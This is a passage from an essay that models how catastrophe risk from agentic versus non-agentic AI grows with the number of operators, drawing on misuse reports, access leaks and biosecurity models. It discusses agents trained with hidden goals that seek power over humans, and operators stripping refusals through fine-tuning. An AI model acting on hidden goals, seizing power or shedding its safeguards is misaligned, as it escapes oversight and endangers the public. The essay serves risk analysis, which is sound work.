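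A guardrail could treat the two kinds of operator differently, because releasing the 0.6 prediction to a well-meaning laboratory lowers the chance of harm, while releasing it to a saboteur raises it. But both may send the same question. If the guardrail can't tell them apart, it has to either give the saboteur a plan or withhold a warning the laboratory would have heeded.

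## How does total risk change as operators are added?

A saboteur with unguarded access can switch the guardrail off. The total risk from a predictor therefore depends on how many operators have such access and how likely each is to misuse it. A short calculation can compare this risk with that of an agent, but all its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

### The basic comparison

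Suppose developers can release either of two equally capable systems. The first is an agent, and with probability m its training gave it hidden goals that will lead to a catastrophe. All copies share that training, so this risk arises only once. The second is a non-agentic predictor, for which we assume m is zero. This assumption favors the predictor, because its designers' theorem shows only that hidden dangers are unlikely.

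With either system, each of N operators has a probability q of causing a catastrophe through misuse, independently of the others. A catastrophe is avoided only if the training went well and no operator misuses the system:

risk with the agent = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − q)^N

risk with the predictor = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With m = 10% and q = 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Operators (N) | Agent | Predictor | Difference in percentage points |
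|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1% | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 1.0% | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 18.6% | 9.5% | 9.0 |
| 100,000 | 66.9% | 63.2% | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | less than 0.001 |

The difference is always m(1 − q)^N, because removing hidden goals helps only if no operator would have caused a catastrophe anyway. That becomes less likely with each added operator, so the benefit shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. Choosing the predictor removes about nine tenths of the total risk with 1,000 operators and about a twentieth with 100,000.

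An m of 10% is consistent with expert opinion, though no survey measures exactly m. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over several anonymous rounds. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they are. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. But the dangerous capabilities category includes malicious people and system failures as well as misaligned AI, so the estimate combines m and q and doesn't show how large either is.

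### When the predictor becomes the riskier design

The predictor can lose its advantage if operators are more likely to misuse it than the agent. Let q_P be the chance of catastrophic misuse per operator for the predictor, and q_A the chance for the agent. When both are small, the predictor is the riskier design if:

N > −ln(1 − m) / (q_P − q_A)

Suppose q_A is still 1 in 100,000 but q_P is twice that, perhaps because the predictor has no safeguards and helps with requests an agent would refuse. With m = 10%, both designs have a total risk of 19% at about 10,500 operators, and the predictor is riskier above that number. At 100,000 operators, the total risk is 86% with the predictor and 67% with the agent.

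The crossover point depends heavily on both inputs:

| Misalignment risk of the agent (m) | q_P is 10% higher than q_A | q_P is twice q_A | q_P is ten times q_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 operators | 1,000 | 110 |
| 10% | 105,000 | 10,500 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 693,000 | 69,000 | 7,700 |

People who think misalignment is very likely can therefore favour the predictor even if it makes misuse considerably easier, but those who put m at 1% have much less reason to, unless few operators will have access.

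The predictor can also lose its advantage if it has more operators than the agent. If each operator's chance of misuse, q, is 1 in 100,000 for both designs, about 10,500 extra operators cancel the benefit of removing a 10% misalignment risk. Suppose regulators let only 1,000 organisations run the agent but let 12,000 run the predictor because it seems safe. The total risk is then 10.9% with the agent and 11.3% with the predictor.

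### Does less agency lead to more misuse?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives a reason to expect q_P to be higher than q_A. The paper discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as future AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. A misaligned AGI agent may try to take power from humans, because power is useful for almost any goal. An AGI agent aligned with its operators does what they want, which may include subjugating everyone else. An operator can't carry out a long and complicated plan with a system that doesn't reliably follow instructions, so making the system reliable removes an obstacle to misuse.

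They think this dilemma may be avoidable. An AGI aligned with everyone's interests, rather than just its operators', would not help one group harm another. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system could in principle be aligned enough not to seize power but not controllable enough for anyone to make it carry out a malicious plan. But partial alignment could also make single acts of misuse much easier while leaving the risk of a takeover almost unchanged.

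The methods that developers use to align a system also let other people change what it does, if they have enough access. Anyone who can send a system questions can try to trick it into ignoring its safety training. People who can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) can reward it for different behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also discuss representation engineering, which changes a system's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. Only the designers can do this, unless someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. An AGI that its designers had aligned with everyone's interests could therefore end up serving whoever had enough access to change it.

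In the formula, such a method lowers m and raises q. Suppose it cuts an agent's m from 10% to 2% but doubles q from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. With 100 operators, the total risk falls from 10.1% to 2.2%, but with more than about 8,500 operators, the method increases the total risk.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. A non-agentic AGI has no such goal, so they conclude that lower agency raises misuse risk, though it reduces misalignment risk. An honest predictor also seems to lack the goal of resisting misuse, since it works equally well whatever its operator wants.

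Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's conclusion has several weak points when applied to a predictor. A predictor can't resist misuse, but its guardrail can withhold an answer, so it may be no easier for users to misuse than an agent that refuses. An agent's refusals stop operators only if the refusals survive tampering, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves note that people can cheaply overwrite a current model's safety training with a little fine-tuning. Suppose q_P is 2 in 100,000 and an agent that refuses would stop half of all catastrophic misuse. If nine in ten of the operators who want to misuse the agent first remove its refusals, it stops only 5% of that misuse. The crossover then moves from 10,500 operators to about 105,000, where the total risk is already 88% with either design.

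Many operators may also prefer an agent that follows instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask who would want an assistant that intentionally resists them. They add that safety researchers often try to make agents correctable, which also makes it easier to give them a harmful purpose. They expect agents less capable than AGI to remain vulnerable to misuse, and they think agency can make misuse more severe because the system can pursue a dangerous goal by itself. A saboteur with a predictor has to build a scaffold to get the same help. The claim that q_P exceeds q_A is therefore most convincing for a very capable agent whose refusals nobody can remove, and no such agent exists.

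In another of their misuse scenarios, a group with a near-monopoly on AGI might be able to take control of humanity, and they doubt that anyone could be trusted with so much power. This risk could easily be overlooked when using the basic formula, because reducing N could raise q if it gives each remaining operator more power over everyone else. For example, ten operators with a 1% chance each of causing a catastrophe create a total risk of 9.6%, about the same as 10,000 operators with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each.

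### When agents fail one operator at a time

People who favour non-agentic design can reply that the basic comparison leaves out much of the danger from agents, because it treats misalignment as a single flaw in the design. An agent can also go wrong separately for each operator. One company might give it a badly worded goal, and another might connect it to a system it should not be able to change.

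Both kinds of failure are plausible. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, notes that many agents run on the same underlying language models, so an alignment failure in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. That is a risk per design. But the study also describes incidents that happened because agents had tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails, running code and modifying databases. Operators can choose which tools to connect, so this risk can differ between operators.

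Let a be the chance that an agent causes a catastrophe for one operator in this way. The formula for the agent becomes:

risk with the agent = 1 − (1 − m)((1 − a)(1 − q_A))^N

If m is zero, so that this is the only misalignment risk, the predictor is safer for every N as long as q_P is below q_A + a, ignoring a tiny correction for both failures happening to the same operator. A positive m makes the agent even riskier. Suppose a is 2 in 100,000, q_A is 1 in 100,000 and q_P is 2 in 100,000. The predictor was riskier above 10,500 operators with the same values of q_A and q_P, but now it is always safer. With 10,000 operators, the total risk is 26% with the agent and 18% with the predictor. The predictor's advantage is small when there are few operators, peaks at about 15 percentage points near 40,000 operators, and then shrinks because a catastrophe becomes almost certain with either design.

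However, operators can bring some of this risk back by building agents with the predictor. If a share s of them do so, and their agents go wrong as often as other agents, the predictor's risk per operator rises from q_P to q_P + s × a. With the figures above, the predictor is still safer in the long run if fewer than half of its operators build such agents. These agents might go wrong less often than others because the predictor inside them has no hidden goals, but an operator could still give them a carelessly written goal.

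The number of designs can also grow. If five agents are trained separately and each has an independent 10% chance of dangerous hidden goals, the chance that at least one has them is 41%. Operators who retrain their copies create something like new designs. If the retraining breaks a predictor's training rule, its m may no longer be zero, and misalignment risk rises with the number of operators who do this.

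### How many operators fit a risk budget?

Comparing two designs doesn't reveal whether either is safe enough. Another approach is to set a limit R on the total risk and work out how many operators it allows. For the predictor:

N = ln(1 − R) / ln(1 − q)

When R and q are small, this is roughly R divided by q.

| Chance of catastrophic misuse per operator (q) | Operators allowed by a 1% limit | Operators allowed by a 10% limit |
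|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 105,000 |

An agent with m = 10% exceeds a 1% limit before anyone has misused it. If its m were 0.5%, it would use about half of the limit, leaving room for about 500 operators at q = 1 in 100,000. The non-agentic design would then allow twice as many operators for the same total risk, but this benefit is lost if the developers let four times as many organisations run the predictor.

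The number of operators allowed also depends on the period the limit covers. If q is 1 in 100,000 per year, a 1% limit over a decade allows only about 100 operators. Developers who publish a model's parameters can't take them back if q turns out to be higher than expected, so they need a limit that covers the whole time people will use the model.

### Models that count attackers

Other researchers have applied similar reasoning to biotechnology, sometimes using estimates from real populations. Like Bostrom, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that wider access enlarges the pool of people who might want a worldwide catastrophe. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts that quotes Ord, argues that leading estimates of such risks are too high. Total risk depends on how many people have access, what they can do, and how many of them would try.

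Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula as the basic comparison. E is the number of people or groups able to end technical civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that each of them does so, on purpose or by accident:

chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how large E might become with biotechnology, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The articles listed about 1.56 million different author names, and almost 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles.

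Sotos thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E, the number of people able to end civilisation, to 10,000. If each of them had a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so each year, there would be a 1% chance of civilisation ending within about ten years. If a million hospital workers had this ability, each worker's yearly chance would have to be a hundred times lower to keep the total risk the same. In both cases, civilisation's median survival time is about 700 years, or about 135 years if the number of capable people grows by 2% a year.

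These calculations show how safe each person would have to be, but they are weak forecasts. P is a guess, and publishing five articles on genetic techniques doesn't mean that someone could make and deliver a weapon. Sotos also assumes that the first attempt always succeeds, which greatly shortens the expected survival time. In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, each of ten billion people has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and humanity lasts 8,000 years on average. If the first attack ended everything, the same starting figures would give an average of less than nine hours.

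Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models attackers who differ in power. An attacker has to complete a series of steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each. Powerful actors are rare, but Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack occurs, the attacker is likely to be one of them. Removing steps can quickly make weaker actors the more likely source.

Suppose ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance of completing each step of an attack, and 10,000 weak ones each have a 20% chance. If all of them try a ten-step attack, about 3.5 powerful actors and 0.001 weak ones succeed on average. If the attack takes three steps, the averages are about 7 powerful actors and 80 weak ones. A predictor that tells operators which methods will work may remove some of the steps, so N in the formula can grow even if the number of laboratories with a copy stays the same.

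When some steps are harder than others, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one is the main limit. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that testing whether a new organism will spread in the real world is vastly harder than the other steps. An organism's spread depends mostly on its surroundings, so nobody can calculate it from the genes alone. A developer would need long and expensive tests, and neither better biotechnology nor AI would supply the missing data. Montague concludes that only well-resourced groups that intend to do harm could create a new organism capable of a global catastrophe.

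If this is right, most additional operators add almost nothing to the risk from new organisms. Suppose only one operator in 1,000 could complete the hardest step. Then 100,000 operators would be no more dangerous than 100 capable ones, and if q is 1 in 100,000 for each capable operator, the total risk would be 0.1%. Montague has good reason to say that a predictor can't supply information the data don't contain. But the argument is about new organisms, and an attacker could copy a known one. Montague expects the world to respond much better to a familiar disease such as smallpox. That response might prevent the worst outcome, but many people could still die.

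Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studies this less extreme danger and includes the effect of AI. The model covers individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It begins with about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. Righetti estimates how many of them could make a virus, how many would try in a given year and how often an attempt would start an epidemic:

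| | Without the AI help | With the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates able to make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| People who could carry out the engineering | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |

The AI help is advice on laboratory work and on planning an attack, which doesn't require an AI agent. Six experts and five highly accurate forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were slightly lower, at 0.1% without the help and 0.6% with it. The ranges are so wide that the model is more useful for identifying which inputs matter than for calculating a reliable total.

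In Righetti's estimates, the number of people capable of making a virus rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people come from groups in which a smaller share would try to make one, so each adds less risk than the average person who was already capable.

Dividing the yearly risk by the number of capable people gives about 1 in 100 million per person per year with AI help. An organisation with 100 such people would have a chance of about 1 in 100,000 over ten years, which happens to match the illustrative q. This makes q less arbitrary, but the estimate covers only one kind of attack. An epidemic in Righetti's model would also kill 2.5 million people, which is far less severe than the end of civilisation that Sotos considers.

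Models that don't count actors can give much lower numbers. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extrapolates from the death tolls of past chemical and biological attacks, which become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. With one attack a year, the yearly chance of an attack that kills over five billion people is about 14 in a million. If a tenth of those led to extinction, the yearly chance of extinction would be 1.4 in a million. This method benefits from using data on real attacks, but it also takes the rate of attacks from the past, so it can't show what would happen if a predictor gave thousands more people the ability to carry one out.

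### Unequal and connected operators

The basic formula gives every operator the same q, but most of the danger may come from a few. In a workshop for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts noted that the top eight sellers of access to hacked networks accounted for 80% of listings. They also said that the hardest part of joining an established ransomware group is getting accepted. One group, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI can't remove that obstacle, so better AI may not increase the number of attackers as much as its technical abilities suggest.

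Suppose one operator in 1,000 has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the others have none. The average q is still 1 in 100,000, and 100,000 operators create a total risk of about 63%. The main difference is that excluding the most dangerous operators now helps far more. If screening kept out 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, the risk would fall to about 10%, while halving the number of operators at random would lower it to 39%.

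A safe first year is weak evidence of future safety, because the operators who join later may be more dangerous. The first 1,000 operators might be carefully chosen laboratories, each with a q of 1 in a million, for a total risk of 0.1%. If the next 99,000 each have a q of 1 in 100,000, the total rises to 63%.

Operators' risks may also be linked. If q is 1 in 100,000 and half of it comes from a single event that would affect every operator, such as a shared forecasting error, 100,000 operators have a total risk of 39% instead of 63%. Competition can instead raise the total risk by making operators less careful. Suppose q is 1 in 100,000 with 1,000 operators and doubles each time the number of operators grows tenfold. The total risk is then 18% with 10,000 operators and 98% with 100,000.

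Adding operators could make the world safer if enough of them work on defences such as vaccines. But if the number of operators grows tenfold, the total risk falls only if q drops to less than a tenth of its previous value. A vaccine that protects everyone might lower q that much for one disease, though it would do nothing about a different kind of attack.

Misalignment and misuse may not be independent either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) models them separately, because misalignment depends on a system's autonomy while misuse need not. But it notes that competition can weaken safeguards, organisational failures can widen access, and people can misuse autonomous systems. It reasonably doesn't specify how to combine these risks, since little is known about that. Multiplying (1 − m) by (1 − q)^N keeps the calculations simple but assumes independence, and a careless developer could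 easily have both a higher m and operators with a higher q.

### If the catastrophe may be impossible

So far q has been a known number. In reality, nobody is sure that a predictor could help one operator cause a global catastrophe at all. Suppose there are even odds that q is zero for everyone, because the catastrophe is impossible, or 1 in 10,000 for everyone. The average is 1 in 20,000, but using that average in the formula gives the wrong answer when N is large:

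| Operators | q is either 0 or 1 in 10,000 | q is certainly 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 99% |

When q is uncertain, the total risk levels off at 50%, because no number of operators can cause an impossible catastrophe. If everyone has the same unknown value, a spread of possible values around the same average P raises the chance of survival. Sotos says that a spread would lower it, which is right only when the values differ between people, since the most dangerous person then matters most.

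This kind of uncertainty also lets people learn from experience. If 10,000 operators use a predictor for the whole period without a catastrophe, the probability that q is 1 in 10,000 falls from 50% to 27%. However, this evidence would apply only to that predictor and similar operators, and a more capable predictor could enable catastrophes that the old one could not.

With m = 10%, the predictor's advantage over the agent levels off at 5 percentage points as operators are added, instead of shrinking to zero. Total risk is then 50% for the predictor and 55% for the agent. Even if the predictor doubles q whenever misuse is possible, it is riskier than the agent only between about 2,600 and 20,400 operators. Beyond that, if misuse can cause a catastrophe, it almost certainly will with either design, so the predictor's greater q adds little risk. The agent's misalignment still adds risk when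 misuse can't cause a catastrophe.

This works only if misalignment could cause a catastrophe even where misuse could not. That might be true if an agent could do things over months or years that no human operator could organise. But the benefit shrinks towards zero again if whatever makes misuse harmless, such as strong defences against disease, would also stop a misaligned agent.

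## How many operators get access in practice, and how many misuse it?

Nobody has widely deployed Scientist AI, so there is no data on how many organisations would run it or misuse it. The available evidence comes from general-purpose AI models, most of which people use as agents.

Some of this evidence should carry over to a powerful predictor, because it would attract many of the same people, and people mainly determine how many organisations a developer admits, how soon outsiders find a way in and how often someone tries to do harm. How much a predictor would help them is less clear, since it can't act until someone builds a scaffold around it. Rivals might also take longer to copy a predictor, since most AI companies are building agents.

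### How access to one restricted model widened

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. These were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

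These partners fall between operators and users. They choose what the model works on and can build scaffolds around it, but Anthropic and a few cloud companies run it. Partners can't change the model's parameters, and Anthropic can cut off a partner's access, so each partner probably adds less risk than an operator with its own copy.

According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos without authorization on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from what earlier hackers had learned about the company's habits. Two weeks later they reportedly still had access but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic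 said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also thought each new partner made a leak more likely. For example, if each organisation independently had a 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. But the actual leak seems to have come through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so it could have happened with any number of partners.

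On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access, bringing the total to about 200. The first 50 had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for access, and that OpenAI was using a similar vetting system. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools.

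The number of operators with access can also fall while a developer keeps control of a model. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported that in mid-June the US government barred all non-US users from Anthropic's most advanced models, and that the company halted access. These models included Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

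The next expansion, which began on 21 August, worked differently. Companies with an enterprise subscription could have Mythos 5 scan their code, but they received only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when people can instruct the model directly, since they can then try to steer it towards harm. These customers are users in the strict sense, and more restricted than most, because they can't choose their own questions. A predictor's developer could similarly let a hospital ask only about drug interactions.

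Direct access widened again on 6 October, when Anthropic opened a programme that offers security professionals three levels of access. Customers on any paid plan can apply, including individual subscribers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). By November the company was offering the same underlying model under two names. Vetted organisations could use it as Mythos 5.2, and everyone else could use it as Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas.

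Within seven months, a model for about 50 organisations had led to one that the public could use behind a guardrail. Most of the growth was in users, and the number of organisations that could run the model without Anthropic's guardrail hardly changed. That number grows much faster when a developer publishes a model's parameters.

### How soon do similar models become public?

When an open-weight model is released, anyone with enough hardware becomes an operator with unguarded access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how many months open-weight models trail closed ones (those whose developers keep the parameters private) in hacking ability. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026,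 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a broader index of ability. For each open-weight model, he took the day its parameters became public and counted back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score:

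| Open-weight model | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses a different index, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. The estimates agree fairly well, but they all start from the day a closed model became available. Developers may have had equally capable models in private for some time before that, so the first organisation with an ability may be further ahead of the public than these estimates indicate.

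Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest gap. The Chinese company Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November 2026, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On Raschka's index it matched Claude Fable 5.1, a guarded public model from the same line as Mythos. The index measures general ability, so this doesn't mean Kimi was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Even so, the release roughly fits Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

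Not everyone who downloads such a model can run it. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. An ordinary home computer has far less memory than that, but people can rent suitable machines, so the number of operators is hard to estimate.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) describes tests that British and American government testers ran in July 2026, shortly before the model's parameters became public. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on about 20, according to TechInformed. But it completed a full 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, as Forkast reports, and its safeguards did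 not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Outside users can't normally do that, so the comparison may overstate the gap for a would-be attacker, who might get more help from a weaker model without safeguards than from a closed model with them.

### Can developers remove the dangerous part?

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but its hacking ability rose steadily during training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced this to security-related material in the training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

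The company then tested the model on real, recently disclosed software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Attackers could also use another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

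Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing a model that would extend the limits of hacking ability, not to make the model harmless. It argued that open access helps defenders too. Maier points out that outsiders can't check Moonshot's comparison with closed models, because Moonshot used its own test.

The developers of a predictor could leave out dangerous data in the same way, but they would probably have the same difficulty. A predictor that can model the spread of disease well enough to help a health ministry will also be able to answer much of what a poisoner wants to ask. An operator with the parameters could train the predictor on the omitted data.

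### Who misuses AI models?

People began giving AI models destructive goals almost as soon as the models could act on them. In 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, an anonymous user ran it in a scaffold called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ChaosGPT gathered information about nuclear weapons and posted tweets to win people over. It was far too weak to do any damage.

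ChaosGPT's goal came from its user, as it would with a predictor, but it is unclear whether this should count as an attempt at catastrophic misuse. The user may have wanted to destroy humanity, or only to amuse or warn people. Estimating q, the chance that one operator causes a catastrophe through misuse, requires this kind of judgement about many cases.

Companies' threat reports describe more serious people with smaller aims. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian propaganda campaign whose accounts the company had banned. The Iranian network used seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI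 says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the centre's local researchers apparently did not know whom they were working for, so they had no reason to refuse. Another Russian campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

Some of Anthropic's cases are more worrying because so few people were involved. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people, apparently undergraduates in the Chinese province of Hunan, who ran groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. In another case, one subscriber used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a surveillance platform.

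The largest collection of misuse cases covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) sorts their activity by a standard list of attackers' techniques. About two thirds of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer distinguishes the most dangerous attackers, and that it now matters more how well they coordinate AI systems to carry out an attack, which is what a scaffold does.

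These cases are not typical of misuse, because Anthropic chose the 832 that it had enough detail to study, and companies tend to publish their most striking investigations. The reports show that some people will misuse a powerful model and what they try to do with it, but they can't show what share of all users do so.

### How much does AI help people without expertise?

The students in Hunan may have been skilled programmers, so their case doesn't show how much AI helps a beginner. Controlled trials are better evidence, and two biology trials from 2026 had very different results.

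*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do physical laboratory tasks related to handling viruses, with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI, so there was no sign of an overall benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

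In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

The difference most likely arose because AI supplied knowledge but not practical skill. If so, a predictor would probably help in the same uneven way. A beginner could use it to find which approach was most likely to work, but would still have to carry it out. This fits the argument that an attack's hardest step limits who can complete it. It also adds uncertainty to Righetti's estimate of how many science graduates could make a virus with AI help, although the trial tested beginners, not graduates.

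The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable, so its null result is weak evidence about a powerful predictor. In hacking, the whole attack takes place on a computer and no laboratory work slows a beginner down, so the second trial may be the better guide.

### Why banned accounts don't give a rate

The number of account bans has changed too much to give a simple estimate of how often people misuse AI. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 update), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (January 2026 update), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

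The number of malicious people is very unlikely to have risen nearly eightfold in six months. The bans cover every kind of rule-breaking, including use of Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In its two 2025 updates, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, while in those from 2026 it also listed its terms of service and its rules on regions. The longer list already applied to the second half of 2025, though, so it doesn't explain the latest jump. More customers, better detection and people opening accounts in bulk could all have contributed, but Anthropic gives no breakdown.

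Some bans are mistakes. Account holders appealed 398,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, which is about 11% of the appealed bans and 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistakes could be higher, because some wrongly banned people will open an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

Calculating a misuse rate also requires the total number of accounts, which Anthropic doesn't publish alongside the bans. If the total were 100 million, the 11.4 million bans would equal about 11% of accounts, and the 832 cyber cases about one account in 120,000. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of almost 14,000 depending on what counts as misuse.

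Even a perfect count of malicious accounts would not give the number of malicious people, because one person may open a new account after each ban and several people may share an account. Anthropic also can't count the people it fails to detect, who may be the most skilled, or anyone who runs an open-weight model privately. Some of these errors make the count too high and others make it too low, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

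### What can a clean record rule out?

The restricted release of Mythos allows a more cautious calculation, because the number of organisations is roughly known. About 200 had access by June 2026, and nobody has reported that any of them used it to cause a catastrophe. If each had the same independent chance q of doing so, the chance that none did would be:

(1 − q)^200

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when q is about 1.5%. By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out higher values of q, but not lower ones, for these organisations over the months they had access. If q were 1.5%, 50 organisations would create a total risk of 53%, so even a value that fits the record could be far too dangerous.

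The illustrative q of 1 in 100,000 is 1,500 times smaller than this limit. Ruling out any q above 1 in 100,000 would take clean records from about 300,000 organisations. If q were exactly 1 in 100,000, giving that many organisations access would carry about a 95% chance of a catastrophe. Developers therefore can't safely learn that q is this low by giving more organisations access and waiting to see what happens.

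Even the 1.5% limit applies only to organisations like these. Anthropic vetted them and ran the model itself, so the limit doesn't extend to strangers with a downloaded copy. The record may also be clean only because Mythos couldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe, in which case it is no evidence of how many of these organisations would misuse a more powerful model.

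## Can limits on access keep the risk down, and what do they cost?

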